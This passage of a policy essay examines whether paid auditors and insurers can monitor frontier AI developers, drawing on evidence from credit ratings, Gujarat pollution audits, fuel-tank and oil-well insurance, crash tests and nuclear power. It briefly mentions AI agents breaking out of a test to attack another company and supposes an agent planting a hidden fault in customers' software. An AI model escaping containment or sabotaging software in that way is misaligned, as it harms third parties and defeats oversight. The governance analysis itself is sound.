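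Both effects are plausible, and they influence different aspects of a monitor's work. Competition gives a monitor a reason to be cheaper, quicker and less intrusive, which developers want and can observe. It gives the monitor a reason to be more accurate only if whoever chooses the monitor wants accuracy. Hadfield and Clark also want government rules to protect the integrity of the private regulators, and their proposal depends almost entirely on how well those rules work.

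### What a third rating agency did

Rating agencies seem better placed than garages to resist, because investors read their grades and may remember the inaccurate ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Their competitor Fitch then grew from less than a tenth of the ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006 in real estate, but barely moved in air, water and road transport. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this uneven growth to compare how the older agencies behaved where Fitch gained a lot and where it gained little.

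Where Fitch gained, the older agencies' ratings went up. An increase of 14 percentage points in its share went with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, the figure fell to one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. The ratings also became less useful. With a low Fitch share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment-grade. With a high Fitch share they were only 2.2 times as likely, so the grade told an investor much less. (These figures come from one of several versions of the test.)

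Companies could not have caused this just by shopping around, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that a strong third agency reduced the profits the other two could expect from a good reputation, and so the effort they put into keeping it. The values of *n* and *r* in the condition had fallen.

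Fitch might instead have expanded in industries where ratings were about to rise for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Accounting figures still predicted defaults as accurately as before, so these companies had not become harder to judge. The matter is not settled, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings* (2015) tested the link between competition and ratings again with further controls for this possibility. Results for government debt are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

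Competition sometimes clearly improves a monitor's work. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began competing with the only existing agency. They also cite evidence that competition improves the work of stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their forecasts and whose mistakes show within months. AI auditors would differ in both respects if developers paid them and failures took years to appear.

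A monopoly monitor can lose its reputation without losing clients, because they have nowhere else to go. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition. For AI, that would favour two or three monitors over one or ten, though the evidence comes from bond ratings and is too indirect to settle the exact number.

### Where reputation works

Fee-paid monitors do not always cheat. One study of Moody's and S&P, which Becker and Milbourn cite, found that from 1997 to 2002 concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. A former Moody's executive called the firm's track record its "bread and butter", and an agency that sells thousands of ratings a year has a lot of repeat business to protect.

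Buyers can also put less trust in a weak certificate. Suppose customers would pay a developer $100 million a year more for a model that a strict auditor had approved, and nothing extra for one approved by an auditor they distrust. A careful developer would then hire the strict auditor and pay it well, so customers would have reason to be wary of a developer that chose a lenient one.

Weil explains the success of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, in a similar way. Manufacturers pay for its tests, but the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want the mark to be reliable. Bystanders whom frontier AI might harm lack the influence that these buyers have.

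Discounting also fails when buyers cannot tell a strict monitor from a lenient one, or when a certificate is useful whether or not anyone believes it. Pension funds and insurers often have to hold bonds above a certain grade, so an inflated grade helps the issuer even if every trader knows it is inflated. A certificate that protected an AI developer in court would also be useful even if nobody believed it.

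A government can supply part of the missing threat by withdrawing a monitor's licence, which takes away all of its business at once, including the clients who liked its leniency. Somebody still has to discover the false report, but rechecking a sample takes far fewer experts than inspecting everyone. Weil therefore overstates the difficulty in arguing that a government able to discover false reports would have little need to outsource the inspections. An experiment in India tested roughly this kind of rechecking.

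### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who sent the report to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator. The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors had to renew their certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

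In practice, much of the data was false. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent independent teams to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the independent teams found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid 24,000 on average.

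The researchers worked with the regulator on an alternative and tried it for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system. They chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineering colleges that never audited such factories rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within about ten days. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

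Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limits. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people. The factories then polluted less, and the dirtiest cut their emissions most. They had good reason to, since the regulator had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the sampled factories in the year before the trial.

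Higher pay alone doesn't explain the change. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, while average pay rose by only 21,000. After costs, a typical honest auditor in the new system therefore earned slightly less than one who invented figures in the old system. In the reputation condition, *r* hardly changed, but the chance of discovery rose and the gain from lying fell, because a factory could no longer reward it with repeat business.

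Some dishonesty remained under the new system, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the independent ones. The researchers tested the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that each change needs the others. Without rechecks, a factory can bribe a well-paid auditor, and without assignment by lot, auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient. Assignment by lot alone fails if the fee is too low to cover the work.

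### Remedies for AI auditors

Assignment by lot would be possible even with only three auditors, since a developer could not punish the one it drew by hiring another. A new team needs months to learn a developer's systems, so it would make sense to draw lots every few years rather than before every inspection. If auditors were paid from a common fund that the developers ran jointly, the developers could together underfund a strict auditor, which is worse than one developer leaving. A compulsory levy with a fee set by the regulator avoids that.

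An auditor whose clients can neither hire nor fire it can still save money by skipping inspections, which cost $5 million per developer in the earlier example. With five clients at a profit of $1 million each, the auditor's future business is worth $45 million, so a one-in-nine chance of discovery is enough to make skipping unprofitable. If a recheck always exposes missing work, the regulator could exceed that chance by rechecking one inspection in five, which for five developers means one extra inspection a year. If the auditor stood to gain the original $20 million, the regulator would have to recheck almost half of the inspections. Removing the client's power to reward its auditor therefore makes rechecking much cheaper.

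Rechecks suit some parts of an AI audit better than others. A second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of the same model, much as the engineering colleges returned to the same chimney, but it can't repeat an interview with an engineer who has since learned which answers caused trouble. Auditors also have no numerical standard, like a legal emissions limit, for judging whether managers ignored a warning, so two honest auditors might disagree without either having done the job badly.

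Compulsory rotation reduces an auditor's incentive to please a client. If an auditor can keep a client for only three more years, a client worth $1 million a year is worth about $2.4 million to it instead of $9 million. But auditors in Gujarat made up numbers even under a three-year limit, because a reputation for leniency can still help an auditor win new clients. After Enron, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended compulsory rotation, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its 2002 reform of auditing. With so few qualified AI auditors, the knowledge lost through rotation without assignment by lot would probably outweigh the gain in independence.

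A monitor liable for false reports would have to pay a penalty as well as lose business. If the monitor with five clients could gain $20 million from a false report, a penalty of about $22 million would be enough to keep it honest when the chance of discovery is 30%. At 5%, the penalty would have to be $355 million, which is more than a small audit firm is likely to own, so the auditor would be as judgment-proof as the developers it inspects. A court would also have to distinguish a dishonest report from an honest mistake. Weil would put the duty on insurers, who have more capital, and make them liable for false risk assessments. For liability to work on an ordinary auditor, rechecks would have to be in place first, because they raise the chance of discovery and so lower the necessary penalty to a sum the auditor could pay.

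## How can an insurer change what a developer does?

An insurer that inspects a developer badly loses money on claims, so it already faces the penalty that a small audit firm could not afford. But its cover also creates moral hazard. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can do a safety regulator's job and could sometimes do it better than the government. Setting a standard and checking whether a firm meets it take a lot of information, which insurers are good at collecting. A shorter version of the article, the Cato Institute's *how insurance substitutes regulation*, adds that nobody pays government regulators by results.

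In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm. But they think most of what insurers do about careless clients only limits the damage, and seldom makes a firm safer than it would have been without insurance.

### From application to claim

*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) sorts insurers' tools into seven categories, but they are easier to follow through the life of a policy, starting with the application. When a developer applies for cover for damage done by its AI agents, the insurer can send a questionnaire, or it can send engineers to check who has access to the model weights, read reports of past incidents and run their own tests. Because the developer wants the policy, it has a reason to cooperate and to fix obvious problems before the engineers arrive.

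The premium is roughly the insurer's expected claims plus a margin for costs and profit. If the premium depends on what the engineers found, every improvement they can see lowers it. The insurer can also offer developers a choice, such as a lower price if they accept continuous monitoring. Careful firms have less to fear from monitoring and so are more likely to accept it, which helps the insurer recognise them. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers tended to choose monitoring and then became 30% safer.

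Abraham and Schwarcz see a deductible as the absence of insurance rather than one of its tools, since the developer bears that part of the loss itself. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size would suggest. That is plausible for faults that lead to frequent claims, since a deductible of $1 million per claim soon adds up, but the same deductible would hardly matter to a developer worried about a $10 billion claim.

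The contract can also set conditions, for example that two people must approve any copying of model weights. The most useful conditions are those an investigator can check after an accident. Access logs show whether two people gave their approval, whereas it is usually open to dispute whether a developer kept a promise to "take reasonable care".

A policy usually runs for a year, and a developer may release several models in that time. The insurer can ask for prompt notice of releases and incidents, or collect data automatically. It also needs the right to act on what it learns before renewal, perhaps by suspending cover for one model until the developer repairs it.

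At renewal, an insurer can raise the price or refuse to cover the developer. Refusal is a serious threat to anyone who cannot operate without insurance. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, points out that most people need home insurance to get a mortgage, and that it is hard to practise law or medicine without liability cover. A frontier developer can train a model without insurance against catastrophes. Trout says it needs ordinary liability and cyber policies to sell to large businesses, but those policies exclude many catastrophes. An insurer that refused to renew such a policy because of poor catastrophe planning would often be giving up premiums to prevent a loss it would never have to pay for.

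After an accident, the insurer investigates before it pays. It can use what it learns about the cause with its other clients, and it may reject the claim if the developer broke a condition of the policy. In liability insurance, carrying out this threat can harm the victims, who would have received the money and may get nothing if the developer has few assets.

The wording of the policy also determines which insurer has a reason to care what the developer does. Suppose an AI agent puts a hidden fault into customers' software in 2026, and the damage is discovered in 2029. The developer's 2026 insurer pays under an "occurrence" policy, but its 2029 insurer pays under a "claims-made" policy, which gives the 2026 insurer less reason to ask how the developer tests its agents. An occurrence policy doesn't fully solve this problem, because the employee who underpriced it in 2026 may have changed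 jobs by 2029.

### One safety measure, several contracts

Suppose a developer has a 0.4% chance each year of an accident for which it would owe $10 billion. For $12 million a year, it could employ a permanent team to look for weaknesses in its agents, which would cut the chance to 0.2%. Its expected liability would fall from $40 million a year to $20 million, so the team is worth its cost. But a judgment-proof developer with only $4 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the team would save it only 0.2% of $4 billion, or $8 million a year, and it would not hire the team.

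If an insurer covers the full $10 billion and charges a premium equal to the claims it expects, the premium is $40 million without the team and $20 million with it. The developer therefore saves $20 million in premiums by spending $12 million on the team.

With a flat premium, the team saves the developer nothing, because the insurer pays for the accident. A flat premium can therefore be worse than no insurance. If the team had cost $6 million, an uninsured developer would have hired it to save $8 million, but an insured one would not have.

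A risk-based premium achieves little if the policy has a low limit. With a limit of $50 million, the team reduces the insurer's expected claims by only $100,000, so the insurer would offer a discount of at most that amount. An accident would still cost the developer everything it owns.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the developer | Does it pay $12 million for the team? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance, $4 billion in assets | $8 million | No |
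| Full cover, risk-based premium | $20 million | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | No |
| $50 million limit, risk-based premium | $8.1 million | No |
| No insurance, $100 billion in assets | $20 million | Yes |

A deductible cannot make up for the flat premium here. For a drop of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of the loss to save the developer an expected $12 million, the developer would have to bear $6 billion of the loss itself, which is more than it has.

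The risk-based premium works only if the insurer notices the improvement. The discount has to reach $12 million out of a possible $20 million, so an insurer that credits less than 60% of the benefit will not persuade the developer. If inspection costs $5 million a year, the figure used earlier, $3 million of the benefit is left over. Quarterly inspections at $20 million a year would cost more than this one measure could justify, though they might lead to several other measures.

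The developer also has to want the policy. Without insurance or the team, it expects to lose $16 million a year (0.4% of $4 billion). With full cover, it would pay $32 million for the premium and the team. It would rather stay uninsured, which is why Trout thinks insurance can correct judgment-proofness only if the law requires firms to buy it.

### When the insurer pays for safety itself

An insurer can pay for risk reduction itself instead of waiting for a developer to respond to prices. Suppose it has just collected a $40 million premium for the coming year. If the developer then hires the team, the insurer's expected claims fall by $20 million, so the insurer could pay the team's full $12 million cost and still gain $8 million.

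Trout, summarising Ben-Shahar and Logue, gives several reasons for an insurer to reduce its clients' risk, even though that risk creates demand for insurance. Safer clients let it charge lower premiums, which attract more customers. Large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice, and a client that accepts advice is probably a good risk.

Competition weakens these motives. Suppose a safeguard takes $30 million of research to develop and then saves $20 million a year in claims. An insurer that paid for the research would need two years to recover the money. But at the next renewal, a rival that had spent nothing on research could offer the now-safer developer a premium of $20 million and take the client. Abraham and Schwarcz raise this problem, and Trout largely agrees. Car insurers avoided it by jointly funding a research institute, but Trout regards such cooperation as the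 exception.

Insurers can also lobby the government to make a safeguard compulsory, as American car insurers did with airbags. A legal requirement applies to every developer, including those with another insurer or none, so no developer gains a cost advantage by leaving the safeguard out. But an insurer has just as much reason to lobby for a cap on damages, which would reduce its payouts without preventing any accidents.

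### What is there to correct?

Trout tries to identify when each side of the debate is right. (He works for an insurance start-up, which did not fund the work. The Centre for the Governance of AI and another non-profit supported it.) He defines the net regulatory effect as the harm that an insurer's efforts prevent, minus the harm that its cover encourages. A well-informed firm that bore the full cost of its accidents would already take the right precautions, so insurance can help only where something distorts the firm's decisions. The size of that distortion determines how large the net regulatory effect could be. How much of that potential an insurer achieves depends on the policyholder, the type of risk, the type of insurer and the insurance market.

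Trout had earlier argued that judgment-proofness, the textbook distortion, was the main distortion in AI, but he concluded, to his surprise, that this is not true of the largest companies. In the example, a developer with $100 billion would hire the team without any insurance. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay the $20 billion that insurers might cover, and a disaster large enough to exceed their assets would exceed the insurance too. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. His argument about the limits of insurance does not depend on this guess.

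The distortions he considers more important also affect rich companies. People often treat very small chances as zero. If the managers of the developer with $100 billion put the chance of an accident at 0.04% rather than 0.4%, and expect the team to halve it, they will value the team at $2 million instead of $20 million. Managers who know the true figure may still ignore it, because someone who stays in the job for four years has a 98.4% chance of leaving before any accident happens, while the cost of the team appears in every budget. A risk-based premium helps with both problems because it turns an unlikely loss into a yearly bill.

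Besides the underfunding of safety research, Trout points out that a developer may expect the government to rescue it and that one company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation. He also thinks the race for market share draws money away from work on rare disasters.

These distortions are weaker when the victims are customers, who can take their business elsewhere. In some economic models, competition for customers even makes firms spend too much on product safety. Bystanders don't have that influence, and managers can't learn from a disaster that has never happened. Trout therefore sees the most potential for insurance in rare catastrophes that harm third parties. He reports a similar pattern in pollution insurance. It appears to have reduced large accidents such as leaks from storage tanks, but its effect on routine pollution has been weak or even harmful.

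His employer's products cover small and medium-sized harm to customers, so this conclusion does not make its current business look good. But he also favours a law making catastrophe cover compulsory, which would create a new market for insurers.

The argument depends on insurers judging rare disasters better than developers do. Trout gives three reasons to think they do. Insurers price risk for a living, those still in business have learned to charge more for uncertain risks, and regulators check whether they could withstand a very bad year. European rules, for instance, require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. That offers limited reassurance here, because the accident in the example happens once in 250 years and so, taken on its own, falls outside the test.

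Trout finds that insurers in past catastrophes had priced the dangers they knew about fairly well, even when the odds were uncertain, but that dangers they had not thought of, such as the attacks of September 2001, caused ruinous losses. Since the summer of 2026, every insurer has known that a developer's agents can break out of a test and attack another company. The other dangers they should consider are much harder to identify. Trout also does not estimate the size of any of these effects, so his framework helps identify where insurance is most likely to reduce harm, but not whether the reduction would justify the cost.

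### How hard will the insurer try?

Frontier developers are few and large, so it is worthwhile for an insurer to study each one. An insurer with many small clients would send them a standard questionnaire, because inspecting each one in detail would cost too much. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million than to smaller ones.

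Insurers prefer to handle a new type of risk by selling small policies, waiting for claims and adjusting their prices. This works reasonably well for chatbot errors but not for catastrophes, where the first claim could ruin the insurer. Insurers must therefore either study catastrophic risks in advance or refuse to cover them. Trout expects most to refuse unless the government intervenes.

Crime is difficult for insurers because criminals change their methods. Better security at one developer can also send thieves to another, so an insurer that covers only the first has little reason to care whether theft falls overall.

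Mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, and insurers that specialise in one industry have the best record. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to share information and put pressure on careless members. Frontier developers might find this harder than most, because each would have to reveal its weaknesses to an organisation that its competitors helped to run. Trout expects the worst results from national compensation funds, such as the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel, in effect a flat premium.

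### Fewer claims, same harm

An insurer wants to reduce its clients' liability, which doesn't always reduce the harm they do. In the earlier example, the developer could cut its expected liability by $20 million a year by spending $12 million on a team to look for weaknesses. Suppose that for $1 million its lawyers could keep internal safety reports out of court, and that half of the victims' claims would fail without those reports. Expected liability would again fall by $20 million, so the insurer could offer the same discount, and the developer would spend $11 million less by choosing the lawyers. The chance of an accident would still be 0.4%, and it might even rise, since engineers find it harder to fix a problem if lawyers discourage them from writing about it.

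Trout considers this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. He cites research that found similar failures in cyber insurance, where lawyers hired by insurers buried damaging information, and in employment insurance, where insurers mainly coached companies to avoid lawsuits.

The danger depends partly on the legal rule. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it took too little care, which courts largely judge by comparing its conduct with the rest of the industry's. Completed checklists are therefore valuable even if nobody acted on them. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Evidence of care no longer helps it, so it has more reason to reduce claims by preventing accidents. Trout favours strict liability for this reason, but it does not remove the problem entirely, because lawyers can still dispute what caused the harm,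 and missing records help them do so.

Negligence liability also weakens the earlier case for letting one insurer cover every developer and pay for safety research. Suppose this insurer develops a new safeguard, and the first developers to adopt it make it normal practice. A developer without the safeguard then becomes easier to sue, and the same insurer pays. Trout points out that a sole insurer may therefore prefer to keep standards low. It would want every developer to meet the industry standard but would have little reason to raise that standard.

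Insurers may also be reluctant to provide safety services because courts can hold them liable for performing those services badly. An insurer that only sends out questionnaires avoids that risk.

A regulator could identify some of insurers' worst demands by asking whether each would still be useful if nobody could sue. Limiting what an AI agent can do without approval would still be useful, but sending every incident report through a law firm would not.

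### Capital without inspection

A bigger policy puts more of the insurer's money at stake, but it does not by itself help outsiders tell a careful policyholder from a careless one. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model of professional firms that use AI, such as radiology groups and translation agencies, rather than the companies that develop it. When a machine writes as well as an expert, clients cannot tell from the finished work whether anyone at the firm still has the skill to catch the machine's mistakes. A firm can demonstrate that skill by promising to pay damages if a mistake gets through. The promise costs a skilled firm less because it will have to pay out less often. It therefore certifies that the firm has kept its human skill, not that an AI model is safe.

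Suppose a firm has $10 million of its own and an insurer adds $90 million, so that the firm can credibly promise $100 million. The firm bears 10% of any payment. If the insurer charges skilled and unskilled firms the same premium, only that 10% share costs an unskilled firm more than a skilled one. Ten per cent of $100 million is $10 million, which the firm could have promised without the insurer. The larger promise is therefore no better at telling the two apart. In general, the amount of capital that helps to distinguish them is at most

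W + (1 + λ)*q*K

Here W is the firm's capital, K is the insurer's, *q* is the probability that an audit reveals whether the firm is skilled, and λ is the insurer's markup on expected claims. With no markup, an audit that works half the time raises the total from $10 million to $55 million. Without an audit, no amount of insurer capital raises the total. The capital can still make promises possible on bigger jobs, but it doesn't widen the range of jobs over which each promise separates skilled firms from unskilled ones.

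The theorems make the strong assumptions that everyone is risk-neutral, that the AI system's mistakes are independent of one another, and that courts enforce the promise. They also assume that each firm must choose between one standard certificate and none, on terms set before it knows whether it is skilled. The basic model has only two types of firm and does not let the insurer turn applicants away, though Bauer later relaxes both restrictions. He proves that the certificate can work, but not that firms will use it, since the model also allows outcomes in which nobody does. His numerical results use illustrative values rather than data.

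The assumption that mistakes are independent is especially poor for frontier developers, because they use similar methods and could fail together. The lesson about audits applies to them more easily. In the example of the developer's safety team, the premium discount also depended on what the insurer could observe, and a larger policy with a flat premium would not have helped.

Bauer's insurer would not choose to audit. If it charges the whole profession one price, it profits by overcharging skilled firms. An audit would cost it money and end the overcharging, while much of the benefit would go to the firms' clients, who pay the insurer nothing. An insurer of AI developers has another reason to inspect, because inspections can lead to repairs that reduce claims. In the earlier example, a $5 million inspection is worth up to $20 million a year in avoided claims to an insurer that covers the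 full $10 billion, but only $100,000 to one that limits its coverage to $50 million.

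## Where have insurers made firms safer, and where have they failed?

Petrol stations in the American Midwest came close to providing a real test of risk-based premiums. In 1988 federal regulators told owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could cover at least $1 million in leak costs. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide this cover. Owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and a petrol tax funded the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

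Private insurers charged more for underground fuel tanks that were more likely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) gives one large insurer's prices, which ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more to buy but saved over $5,300 in premiums during its life. A past leak added 10% to 20% to the premium. When three insurers were asked to cover three bare steel tanks from 1975, one refused to insure them and the other two charged more than four times what they charged for new tanks.

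Leaks became rarer everywhere in the 1990s because owners had until 1998 to meet federal standards against corrosion. After the switch, Michigan's yearly rate fell from 6.51 to 2.56 leaks per 100 sites, while Illinois's fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this extra decline avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

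They also checked other explanations. Michigan's stations did not close any faster than those in Illinois. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they risked fines of $11,000 a day, and buyers usually test the soil before they take over a station. Michigan did start with older tanks and more leaks, so its leak rate had more room to fall. But catching up doesn't fully explain the result, because Michigan's rate was lower than Illinois's in most years after 1995. Still, only one state switched, and something else may have changed there at the same time.

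Both groups of owners had insurance, so the study compares a risk-based price with a flat one. It doesn't show whether insured owners took more care than they would have if uninsured and fully liable, which is the comparison Trout's net regulatory effect requires. Many stations were small businesses that could not have paid for a serious leak, so liability alone would probably have worked badly.

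### Oil wells in Texas

A 2001 Texas law comes closer to providing the missing comparison. It required every oil and gas producer to post a bond, which is usually an insurer's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the producer fails to carry out duties such as plugging a dry well. Many small producers had operated without one. The requirement took effect when each firm renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the regulator had assigned the renewal months, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare firms with and without bonds in the same month.

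Insurers set the price based on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The price was evidently too high for some firms. Boomhower's online appendix shows that 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry that year, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Departing firms abandoned about three unplugged wells a month after the change, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

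Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69%, but this figure is less reliable. Boomhower could not match blowouts to individual firms, so he used statewide counts. He also dated the change from June 2001, nine months before the first firm needed a bond. When he used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated drop was 51%. The other Texas rule changes in those years were mostly procedural and don't seem to explain the drop.

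The insurers in this case reduced harm mainly by refusing the worst firms or charging them more, without needing to inspect wells or teach anyone to drill safely. A bond also creates less moral hazard than ordinary liability insurance, because an insurer that pays out can claim the money back from the driller. Texas is therefore good evidence for compulsory cover where firms lack the assets to pay for the damage they cause, but it only weakly supports the claim that insurers improve the firms they keep as clients.

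The problem has since returned through transfers of wells between firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue American wells often pass to low-revenue firms, and that owners are less likely to plug a well after a transfer. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* quotes an account of ageing wells passing through three or four owners until they reach one who cannot afford to plug them. A fixed-sum bond does little to stop this when the cleanup costs more than the bond. An AI developer could likewise move a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets.

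### Crash tests

American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, say that its crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. (Dattani and Kvist founded the insurance start-up that Trout works for.) But the rate had already fallen from about 18 deaths per 100 million miles in 1925 to about five in 1959, before the Institute had tested anything. Federal safety standards, seat-belt laws, better roads and better emergency medicine also contributed after that, so the Institute's contribution is hard to isolate.

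The Institute's influence on car design is easier to see. In 2012 it began running crash tests in which only the front corner on the driver's side hit the barrier. Only three of the first 11 models did acceptably well. Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, because buyers read the ratings. In 2016 the Institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had all earned a good rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating for the passenger's side. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side they expected the Institute to test. The Institute responded by rating the passenger's side too.

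In a 2004 study that Trout cites, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that drivers become less careful when insured (moral hazard), which leads to more road deaths. So car insurers have probably made cars safer but drivers more careless, and the Institute's record alone can't show which effect is larger.

### Nuclear power

Insurers at first offered no cover for American nuclear power plants, and Trout says the government had to force them into the market. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers formed pools in which many companies each took a small share of the risk, and offered $60 million of cover per plant. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law capped the industry's liability at the total. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's cover with cover that the operators would fund themselves.

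American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, now covers each US nuclear power site for $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which adds about $15 billion across 95 reactors. After a serious accident, the operator's cover pays victims even if a supplier was to blame, and victims don't have to prove negligence.

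This second layer does little to punish carelessness, but it gives owners a reason to monitor one another. Suppose an accident does $10.5 billion of damage. The insurance pays $500 million, and the owners owe about $105 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same share as everyone else, about 1%. Every owner also pays that share when any of the other 94 reactors has an accident, so if all the reactors are equally risky, nearly 99% of what an owner can expect to pay is for accidents at other reactors. Each owner would still prefer to leave the monitoring to others.

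According to Trout, the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums by an "Engineering Rating Factor" based on the inspections. It also has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover, so rivals can't win that business after the pool has made a plant safer. But liability insurance for a site with one reactor costs around $1 million a year, roughly what a large reactor earns from a day's electricity, so a discount would persuade few owners to rebuild a cooling system.

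Nuclear plant owners have more at stake in damage to the plant than in liability to others. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, liability insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, of which property insurance covered only $300 million. American utilities had set up a mutual insurer for damage to their plants in 1973. In 1980 they founded another, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, at first to pay for replacement power while a reactor was out of service. Nuclear Electric, which later absorbed the older mutual, sends its own inspectors and can demand extra premiums from every member after a large loss.

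The accident also exposed how little the utilities told each other. It became serious because a relief valve stuck open and the staff misread what was happening. The same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, but the reactor there was running at low power and the staff closed off the leak in time. Nobody passed on an effective warning to other plants. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects reports of such events and circulates the lessons.

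It also inspects every plant about once every two years. A team of around 20 spends about two weeks watching people work. The team includes staff on loan from other utilities, who know the job and take ideas back to their own utilities. The team's report and the plant's grade, from one to five, are confidential, but the chief executives of all the utilities learn the grades at a yearly meeting. The mutual insurer made membership a condition of cover and considered the grades when setting premiums.

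At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, criticism from peers led to the chief executive's departure, but only after the government had shut the plant. The Institute's inspectors had criticised the plant's management for years, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators slept in the control room. The Institute's president then wrote the company a damning letter meant for its board, and the two top executives soon left.

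American reactors became much safer by the obvious measures. In 1980 a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By around 2000 a typical reactor went a whole year without such a shutdown. It is hard to say how much of this came from insurance, because every plant had the same liability pool, peer inspectors and government regulator, which leaves no group of uninspected plants to compare. The regulator also tightened its own rules after 1979, and from the late 1990s many reactors passed to companies that earned money only while the reactor ran, which gave them another reason to avoid shutdowns.

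Sharing the cost of accidents seems not to have been enough to start peer inspection. The utilities had owned a mutual insurer since 1973, and the 1975 law made them share liability, but they founded the Institute only after the Three Mile Island accident. At that time, an owner owed at most $5 million for each reactor it owned if someone else had an accident. The utilities were probably motivated more by fear that another accident would shut down the whole industry.

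Even three sets of inspectors can miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had been corroding the lid of the reactor vessel for years. It had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

### The insurers who did not watch

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, for example over false accounts, so its sellers should want the companies they insure to be honest. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout the trade. They found that underwriters studied a company's finances and managers before setting a price, but afterwards did almost nothing to monitor the company or make it change.

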